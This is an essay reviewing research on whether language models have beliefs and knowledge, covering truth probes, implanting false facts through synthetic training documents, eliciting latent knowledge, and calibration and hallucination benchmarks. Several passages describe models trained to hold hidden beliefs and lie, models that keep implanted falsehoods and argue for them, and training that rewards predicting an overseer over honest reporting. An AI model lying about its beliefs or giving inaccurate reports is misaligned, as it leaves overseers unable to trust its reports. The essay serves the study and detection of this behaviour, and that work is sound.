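Uniformity requires the model to encode truth in the same way for every subject. Suppose that activations point one way for true sentences about cities and the opposite way for true sentences about numbers, and that later layers take the subject into account. The model would work just as well, but a researcher who had learned to read the state from sentences about cities would misclassify every sentence about numbers.

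Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the last condition, use, with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew reverses them and makes excellent forecasts. The nephew's forecasts come entirely from what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts. A probe could likewise extract accurate verdicts from activations that the model uses in some other way.

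Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that the state guided the advice. The test is harder when we don't know the model's goal, because a liar relies on true beliefs as much as an honest person does.

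### Probes trained on true and false statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early and influential truth probe, described in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). They ran statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" through two models with about seven billion parameters each. They recorded the activations at five of the 32 layers and trained a small network to estimate from them the probability that the statement was true. The statements covered six subjects, and they trained the probe on five and tested it on the sixth so that it could not succeed by learning about a single subject.

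Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30b, a larger model. The probe for the last layer correctly classified 83% of statements about scientific facts and 72% of statements about companies. When they inserted negations into the scientific statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, depending on the layer. They then trained new probes on the original scientific statements, without the negations, and on 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements only reached 53% to 60%.

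A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify each negated statement the same way as the original and be right about 17% of the time. One that detected "true and contains no negation" would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. The actual scores fall between these, so neither explanation accounts for them alone. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that nearly coincide with truth in such data, including being commonly believed and being written in the style of Wikipedia. Researchers can add negations to the training data, but they cannot separate truth from every such property, because they can label only statements on which people agree.

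### A probe trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a statement $x^+$ that answers yes and a statement $x^-$ that answers no. They run both through the model and record the activations. From these they subtract the average for all the yes statements or all the no statements, so that the word "yes" or "no" does not give the difference away. The probe then converts each result into a probability $p$, and training adjusts the probe to reduce the average of

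$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero. The formula does not include which statement is true, so it does not fix which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings, so the lowest possible score is 50%.

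Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each real one, the model UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations apparently still separated right answers from wrong ones even though its output had become less accurate. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence for this comes from one model.

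Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Its average outputs in those layers were 0.97 and 0.99 for statements without the word, and 0.04 and 0.01 for statements with it.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the difficulty is general. However questions are sorted into two groups, for example by whether they mention an animal, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 for $x^+$ and 0 for $x^-$ in one group and the reverse in the other. We should expect beliefs to be coherent across a statement and its negation, but countless states that have nothing to do with truth also have this coherence.

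### What newer probes detect

Later work offers a better account of why negation causes trouble. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a method by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that describes activations with two directions: $t_G$, which separates true from false in general, and $t_P$, which reverses when the sentence contains a negation. If $\tau$ is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and $s$ is 1 for sentences without a negation and −1 for those with one, the activations are roughly

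$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for sentences of that kind. A probe trained only on sentences without negation will tend to point along $t_G + t_P$. Negated sentences differ along $t_G - t_P$, and the product of these two directions is $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$. If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the product is negative and the probe gets negated sentences the wrong way round.

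*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a pattern that fits this description. Probes trained on sentences without negation were nearly perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer onward. In layers 4 to 10, however, they ranked almost every false negated sentence above the true ones, and they ranked both negated and non-negated sentences correctly only in the middle layers. A researcher who checked only sentences without negation would have no reason to prefer the middle layers. Choosing too early a layer cannot fully explain the previous failures, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann read the last few layers of their model.

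*Social Priors* fitted the general direction $t_G$ once, on Qwen3-32B, and then used it without further training in 15 models. A randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one between 94% and 100% of the time. That is much better than the early probes, but at a threshold strict enough to give false alarms only 1% of the time, the probe typically caught just half of its targets.

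Other tests are less favourable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of familiar statements and argues that what the probes detect depends on superficial resemblance. A model may also have no internal classification of a statement as true or false, for example if the statement is about a village it has no information on. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises the assumptions behind existing probes and proposes a probe with more than two possible outputs.

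A perfect truth detector would be a poor belief detector, because it would never detect a false belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes' outputs sometimes differed from the facts, but they helped to predict whether a model would retract an answer. This suggests that the probes were detecting the model's own judgement, so some of a probe's apparent errors about truth may be correct readings of what the model believes.

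A harder problem arises when a model plays a character who takes false things to be true, such as a conspiracy theorist. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters and used them to test eight probes. Many failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. A probe might still detect what the character believes, but that would not show whether the model has a different belief of its own.

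In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite, and used their written reasoning to check that they held those beliefs. On 31 other models that a prompt had induced to lie, four lie detectors worked better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse. One that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

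### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by trying to give a model a particular belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, including that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, and editing the weights directly, which worked poorly.

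To test whether the claim affected more than direct answers, they asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The model generally responded as if cakes bake at 450°F. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Putting such a claim in the prompt had similar effects.

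The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They either told it that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often abandoned it. Those trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference to a version of Qwen3-32B trained in the same way. In one case it wrote that 350°F is common advice and still recommended 450°F.

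*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make prompts more convincing by training models on documents that agreed with claims in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the models were still easier to argue out of the claims than models in which the claims had been implanted by documents alone.

The prompted models abandoned the claims under pressure, which Slocum and colleagues take as a sign that the models never really believed them. That doesn't follow, because a person can believe a rumour and still give it up when a friend objects. Smith and colleagues also argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may still be honest.

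Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from documents or from the prompt. The exceptions were the most absurd claims. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. The probes detected most of the false claims, including ones on subjects left out of their training. But they missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

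In these cases, training on the synthetic documents had the least to overturn. The researchers had chosen surprising recent events, so the model often favoured the false version even before that training. For the other claims, a detectable difference need not mean that the model disbelieves them. One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

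The model trained on the false law of gravity is the most puzzling case. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as the error. A model that relied on a single true-or-false tag for the law in every task would not behave this way.

### Reading a log of a model's thoughts

A probe checks claims that a researcher thought of in advance. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious aim, "thought logging", in which a second system would examine a model's computations and keep a running list of the model's beliefs, desires and suppositions. A log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

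The log would need whole propositions, because the concepts of killing and humans may both be active whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It would also need to record the attitude, since believing that a war has started is very different from wanting to start one. No log could be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or that Mars is made of cheese, and so on endlessly. Chalmers suggests listing only active judgements, or the most important ones.

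Chalmers would work out what a state represents from both the information it carries and how the system uses it. Current methods do only part of this. Probes rely mainly on information, and training one requires knowing which statements are true. The method that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature produces a long list of concepts without researchers having to choose them in advance, but it doesn't show how the concepts combine. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this by training probes to find names and countries in the activations, and another to detect which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can be used to recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, though only in very simple artificial settings. A written chain of thought is already in sentences, but it may omit or misstate the reasons for an answer.

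Chalmers avoids arguments about whether AI has a mind by allowing "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have, such as representing the room as 60 degrees and aiming for 70. This makes it easier to start logging a model's attitudes, but even a perfect log would leave open whether the model believes anything in the ordinary sense. Chalmers treats that as a separate project and expects the dispute to be partly about words.

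### Why rewarding correct answers may not produce honest ones

It would be simpler to train a model to report its own beliefs, including beliefs about things its developers cannot check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved in June that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee this. They represent a model's beliefs as its own picture $A$ of what causes what. Given its observations $o$, an answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if no other value $y'$ is more probable according to that picture:

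$$\Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y' \mid o).$$

The answer is truthful if $Y$ really is $y$. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record will sometimes be honest but wrong.

Suppose that developers reward a model for saying correctly whether computer programs contain bugs, as judged by an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training programs but would miss some subtler bugs. One possible model reports its own best guess, and another predicts what the engineer would say. Both answer every training question correctly and earn the same reward, but they give different answers about a program with a bug that the engineer would miss. If the training method doesn't favor either of two models that do equally well, it may produce either one. The problem is worse if the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, because the model that copies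 the engineer then earns more reward.

The theorem assumes that training selects only on performance, and that models are ideally capable and share their developers' concepts. Real training may favour one of the two models, for instance because it is simpler, and the theorem does not estimate how often training would produce the dishonest one. Friedl and colleagues do not rule out methods that use evidence from inside the model, and they recommend research on them. The theorem is not evidence about whether networks have beliefs, because its definition of honesty already assumes that they do.

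Examining a model's internals will help only if we can distinguish the model's own opinion from its prediction of ours. A probe trained on the engineer's labels has the same ambiguity as the model, because "contains a bug" and "the engineer would say it contains a bug" give the same label for every example. Levinstein and Herrmann had already listed "believed by person X" among the properties that a truth probe might detect instead of truth.

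### One belief state or many

None of these experiments identifies a state that clearly meets all four conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that if no such state exists, attributing beliefs to language models will be much less useful. But they allow that a model could track the truth in different ways for different subjects, and would then have beliefs in some sense without one belief-like state that covers all subjects.

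They describe uniformity as a practical condition that depends on what researchers can currently measure. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth can differ even between statements about cities and the negations of those statements, and that probes for more complicated sentences work better at later layers. The second finding makes sense if a network has to evaluate two claims before it can evaluate the sentence that joins them. A probe that reads a single layer would miss part of this process, but researchers with a better method might find that the process is quite regular.

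Representationalism requires each belief to be a state with a content and the right effects, but it does not require a single direction for truth. The network trained on Othello has a separate direction for each square, and changing one changes the moves it predicts, but the network does not need to tag the sentence "C4 is occupied" as true. Chalmers likewise holds that a system can have beliefs even if its design has no component devoted to them. So failing to find a general truth direction counts against the idea that a model checks sentences against a single internal standard, but a model could have beliefs without doing that.

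A common tag would, however, have explained how believing that Paris is in Spain differs from supposing it for a story. Without one, the difference has to lie in how the model uses the content. A supposition should stop affecting the model's answers when the story ends, while a belief should continue to affect them when the subject comes up in another context.

By this standard, the model that adopted 450°F has something much like a belief about cakes, because it uses the false temperature in its recipes, its code for ovens and its replies to objections. The model with the false law of gravity is closer to a person who knows that the clocks have changed and still arrives an hour late. We would hesitate to say simply that such a person does or does not believe it is eleven o'clock. If most of a model's apparent beliefs each affected its answers to only one kind of question, that would be a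 much better reason to deny that it has beliefs than the lack of a single truth direction.

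## Knowledge: truth, justification and luck

The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents may believe that cakes bake at 450°F, but it does not know this, because the claim is false. A model that says 350°F is right, but whether it knows this depends on what knowledge requires besides true belief. If someone is convinced that a horse will win because she likes its name, and it does win, her belief was true, but she didn't know the horse would win.

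### A sheep behind a dog

On the traditional account, you know something if it is true, you believe it, and your belief is justified, meaning that you have good grounds for it. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that these conditions are not enough. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is actually a dog, but there is a sheep behind it, out of sight. John's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he is right by luck.

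One repair is to deny that a belief is knowledge if it depends on a false step, which in John's case is that the animal he sees is a sheep. Reliabilists instead redefine justification, counting a belief as justified if the process that formed it usually yields true beliefs. But looking at animals in fields is usually a good way to identify them, so John's belief still counts as justified, and reliabilists need a further condition to exclude luck.

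*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a version of Gettier's problem in AI agents, which are programs that let a model use tools. Many agent frameworks treat whatever a tool returns as an observation, even if another model generated it. Suppose an agent asks a stock-checking tool how many chairs are in a warehouse. The tool can't reach the database, so it generates a plausible number, 40. If there happen to be 40 chairs, the agent's report is true and a log entry seems to support it, but the number in that entry didn't come from any count of the chairs.

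### Five definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists, whether they agreed with each definition.

| Definition | What a model needs in order to know a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
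|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true. The model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it. | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a traceable justification. | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank". | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
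| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it only because it aims at the truth. | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | The model probably has a true belief in the claim and in the relevant claims that follow from it. | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The true-belief definition comes from Crispin Sartwell, who holds that a lucky guess is not knowledge because it is not a belief, which has to fit into a system of other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on this definition the model doesn't know that they are.

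That seems too strict. People say that mammals don't lay eggs, or that birds fly, without meaning that there are no exceptions. Requiring people to believe everything that follows from what they know would also leave them with hardly any knowledge, since the axioms of arithmetic imply countless theorems that nobody has thought of. The useful-prediction definition, based on J. L. Austin, covers only relevant consequences and allows some errors. Fierro and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 meets it.

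To test for justified true belief, they suggest tracing the claim to a training document or checking the model's reasoning. Llama 3 passed this test as well, by explaining step by step why platypuses count as mammals. However, the steps a model writes may not be what produced its answer. The definition also requires the model to be partly interpretable, which makes what it knows depend on what researchers can discover about it, whereas people knew where they lived long before anyone could explain how memory works.

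The virtue definition, which was the most popular among philosophers, is meant to exclude luck. Linda Zagzebski imagines a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because somebody fabricated the evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer. The right man is punished, but by luck rather than because the judge did well. To apply this to models, Fierro and colleagues suggest looking for an internal difference between recalling and guessing, or testing whether a model's activations distinguish reliable training text from unreliable text.

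The "knowledge bank" view loosely renders Timothy Williamson's claim that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. Its simplest reading implies that a model knows whatever it outputs, including falsehoods. Williamson holds that only truths can be known, so the 84% who disagreed with the "knowledge bank" view were not necessarily rejecting his.

When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). Fierro and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the groups' different definitions of knowledge. But both groups liked the virtue and justification definitions, so they may also have disagreed about what the models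 of 2024 could do.

### Instrumental knowledge

L. A. Paul proposed a less demanding definition of knowledge in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. On this definition, a language model has an instrumental belief about something when it uses next-word generation, the instrument, to produce a statement about it. The model has instrumental knowledge if that belief is true and the model is reliable in the context.

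Paul gives the example of the Koraku-en garden. If a model tells a user that the garden is in the Japanese city of Okayama, it has the instrumental belief that the garden is there. If the model usually answers such questions correctly, it is reliable in that context. Since the garden is in Okayama, the model knows where it is, even if it has no idea what a garden is like. Paul compares language models with worms and ants. An ant that regularly finds its way back to the nest is not just lucky, and we can say it knows the way without supposing that it could describe the route.

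This definition may attribute knowledge too easily. A talking clock reliably announces the right time, so it seems to know what time it is. The definition also gives odd results when a model plays a character. If believing something just means saying it, a model playing a flat-earther believes that the Earth is flat, and no model can ever lie. One could rule out the clock by requiring more of the belief, for example that it also guide the model's decisions when the question takes another form, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiments.

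Piccinini and Hetherington defend a stricter view. To know a fact, you must know how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact itself, and use it to guide your actions when needed. Some ants might meet this standard more easily than a chatbot. A desert ant tracks its position from its own movements and uses this to walk home, whereas the model is connected to Okayama through what other people wrote.

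In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to an earlier version of the proposal by Ilker Yildirim and Paul. They argue that language models are tools, like maps and abacuses, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. A map, for example, does not know the way home. But being useful to somebody doesn't rule out knowledge, since a guide dog is useful to its owner and also knows the way to the shops.

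Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction does not require knowledge of causes. If you see green, yellow and red light on a wall over and over, you can predict that green comes next without knowing that there is a traffic light outside, or what would make the pattern stop. This is a good reason to distinguish prediction from an understanding of causes, but a weaker reason to deny all knowledge, because you do know that green comes next. They also point out that psychologists usually use "instrumental knowledge" for what an animal learns from the effects of its own actions. A language model that edits a program and runs the tests learns something in this way, though it usually retains it only for the rest of the session.

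Paul assumes that language models lack world models and infers that their knowledge is merely instrumental. The assumption is too strong as a general claim, because the Othello network represents the board and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a representation of Texas to find the state's capital. The definition does not depend on the assumption, since none of its three clauses mentions world models. But without the assumption, a model's knowledge may be *merely* instrumental on some subjects and not on others.

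### Reliable at what?

The clause about reliability raises the generality problem, an old difficulty for reliabilism. "Where is Koraku-en?" can count as a question about Japanese gardens, about geography or about facts in general, and a model may have a different success rate for each.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, show how large such differences can be. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model answered each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. The questions covered the fact in two directions, with two wordings for each. For example, one can ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

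When Gemini 3 Pro answered without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the facts it had encoded from the most-viewed fifth of pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order in the article, and 74% when that order was reversed. Rewording a question made no significant difference. A model could therefore count as reliable when the question names Oasis and unreliable when it names the Boardwalk, although the fact is the same.

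The reliability clause can add almost nothing to the requirement of truth if we settle the context by grouping together the questions that a model answers by the same internal process. Suppose the model has a separate stored link from Koraku-en to Okayama. The group then contains only questions about where Koraku-en is. The link will give the same answer almost every time, so it will be almost always right if that answer is true and almost always wrong if it is false.

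It seems better to include the process that created the link and ask how often training on text of this kind leads a model to store truths rather than falsehoods. This also fits the usual form of reliabilism, which concerns how a belief was formed.

### Right because of a myth

How a model acquired an answer also matters because it can reach a truth through a falsehood. Napoleon was about 1.68 metres tall, roughly average for a Frenchman of his time, but many people say he was tiny. Suppose a model has picked up this myth and has no information about George Washington's height. When asked which of the two was taller, it says Washington, which is true, since Washington was about 1.88 metres tall. Like John, the model has reached a truth through a falsehood, and the many texts that repeat the myth might even count as a justification.

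An accuracy test may not reveal this. If nine in ten of the people whom users compare with Napoleon were taller than he was, a model that always names the other person will be right 90% of the time. On Paul's definition, it seems to know that Washington was taller. But it would have given the same answer if Washington had been 1.65 metres tall and his real height had never appeared in the training text. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false, which excludes such cases.

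To test whether the model's answer was right by luck, a researcher could ask it to compare Napoleon with people who were slightly shorter. If it still names the other person as the taller, its answer about Washington probably did not depend on the two men's actual heights. The researcher could also suppress the features for shortness while the model processes Napoleon's name and see whether the answer changes.

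A written chain of thought may also reveal a false step, such as the claim that Napoleon was 1.5 metres tall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that invented facts in a model's reasoning systematically made its final answer less likely to be correct. If the answer is correct despite a false step, it may be right by luck.

### Current hallucination rates

When a language model states a falsehood as fact, people call it a hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how often this happens on difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. A model gains a point for each correct answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and scores zero for declining to answer. Total scores range from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even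 though the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong. On the remaining 9%, it declines or gives a partial answer. For a reliabilist, the interesting figure is how many of its definite answers are true, which is

$$\frac{79}{79 + 12} \approx 87\%.$$

The published hallucination rate instead counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, which for Fable 5.2 is about $12/21$, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it usually declines to answer when it doesn't know. A low hallucination rate therefore shows that a model holds back when it doesn't know the answer, but the model may still know very little.

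Changes in how developers calculate hallucination rates can also change the published figures. Fortune (2026) reported that in September, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

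### Whether models can tell when they are right

If a model is well calibrated, its stated confidence matches its accuracy: about 70% of the answers that it gives with 70% confidence are right. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They used the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

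where $p_i$ is the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so this doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. But a perfectly calibrated model's expected score can't exceed 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367, was clearly miscalibrated.

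The test included questions that no model could be expected to answer, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models usually reported 25% confidence on these, so they can recognise at least some gaps in their knowledge.

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to pick out the answer written by a teenager. For five of them, higher confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or associated with lower accuracy. To explain this, the paper cites Xie and colleagues, who found that training on example answers tends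 to keep confidence calibrated, while training with rewards encourages overconfidence.

A model's confidence can be far too high and still be informative. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13 unsuitable ones and had the model attempt the other 87. It had given itself a 62% chance on average but settled only nine, or 10%. However, it settled four of the 17 problems it had been most confident about, and only five of the other 70.

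The researchers' choice of problems probably made the model look more overconfident than it was. Even when a forecaster's estimates are right on average, some are too high and others too low, and a list of problems chosen for their high estimates will contain more of the overestimates. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the 54 solutions the model predicted and the nine it found.

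A poorly calibrated model may still know individual facts, just as a nervous pupil may know the date of a battle and say she is only half sure. But if a model is 98% confident of nearly everything, we can't use its confidence to separate what it believes from what it is guessing. This is a problem for the definitions by Fierro and colleagues, which equate belief with high confidence.

Information about whether an answer is right may be available inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether they were right. The direction for their stated confidence was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four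 to seven.

### Answers that models encode but do not give

Models may also encode correct answers that they don't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured how often the right one scored higher. Their scoring methods included the probability that the model would generate the answer and a probe trained to detect correct answers from the model's activations.

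For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The generation probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

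Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues describe such answers as perfectly known.

That description goes too far, because the ranking only compares answers with one another. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 47% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. Neither figure suggests a firm belief that Volvo makes the bus. The probe may also have used a shortcut, since a product's name often includes its maker's name.

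Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap without using probes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 26% to 34% of them when they had to answer at once. When the models could reason first, this fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped the models recall facts they had already encoded. Models also did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones when the questions were multiple-choice.

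Paul's definition implies that a model does not know an answer until it produces it. But we usually say that someone with a name on the tip of her tongue knows the name, particularly if it comes to her a minute later. By the same standard, a model that can name the band after some reasoning already knew it. The Volvo answer is a weaker case, since the model would practically never have said "Volvo Buses" without help. But Gekhman and colleagues found that asking models whether each answer was true ranked the answers better than using how likely the models were to generate them. So some of the knowledge a probe finds may also be accessible by asking the model a different question.

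### Learning from what people wrote

People learn most of what they know from others. A child knows her date of birth because her parents told her, and most adults know that Neptune exists without having seen it. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony. David Hume thought we need evidence that our informants are reliable, while Thomas Reid thought we may trust them unless we have a reason for doubt.

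On Reid's view, a language model looks quite like the child. The child can't check the date, but she knows it because her parents know it and usually tell her the truth. If most of a model's training text about Koraku-en comes from people who have been there or consulted good sources, the model's answer depends on their knowledge in a similar way.

The comparison is less convincing where sources disagree. Even a trusting listener can notice that a speaker is joking or has been wrong before. Training adjusts a model's parameters to predict a hoax just as it does to predict an encyclopedia, and a model that can tell the two apart may still not discount the hoax in its own answers. The model taught the false baking temperature still recommended 450°F after being warned about its training.

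A learner that cannot judge its sources may also mistake repetition for agreement. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that three witnesses who are each right 70% of the time all say that it is true. If they formed their opinions independently, the odds in its favour are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7,$$

which is a probability of about 93%. If two of them merely copied the third, the probability is still 70%. A model that saw the same sentence three times in training would need some way of telling these cases apart. Developers can remove exact duplicates, but a rumour often spreads in different words.

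None of this rules out knowledge through training. Other people can do the checking, as editors and scientists do for readers who cannot. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls the result "derivative answerability", meaning that earlier corrections to what people wrote still influence what a model produces. But this gives new evidence no way to correct the answer. A laboratory that reports 3.2 milligrams of lead in a sample can recalibrate its instruments and repeat the measurement. A text-only model might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, and if the number is wrong, nothing in the sample can change it.

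Reynolds therefore assesses a model together with whatever tools and human reviewers are available for a task. A search tool can supply a missing record, and running a program can reveal a bug, but neither helps if the record is a guess, as with the 40 chairs. Each tool also helps only with certain questions. If Koraku-en changes its opening hours, a model that can read the garden's website can give the new hours, but without that access it will probably give the hours in its training text.

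## Understanding as having a general rule instead of stored cases

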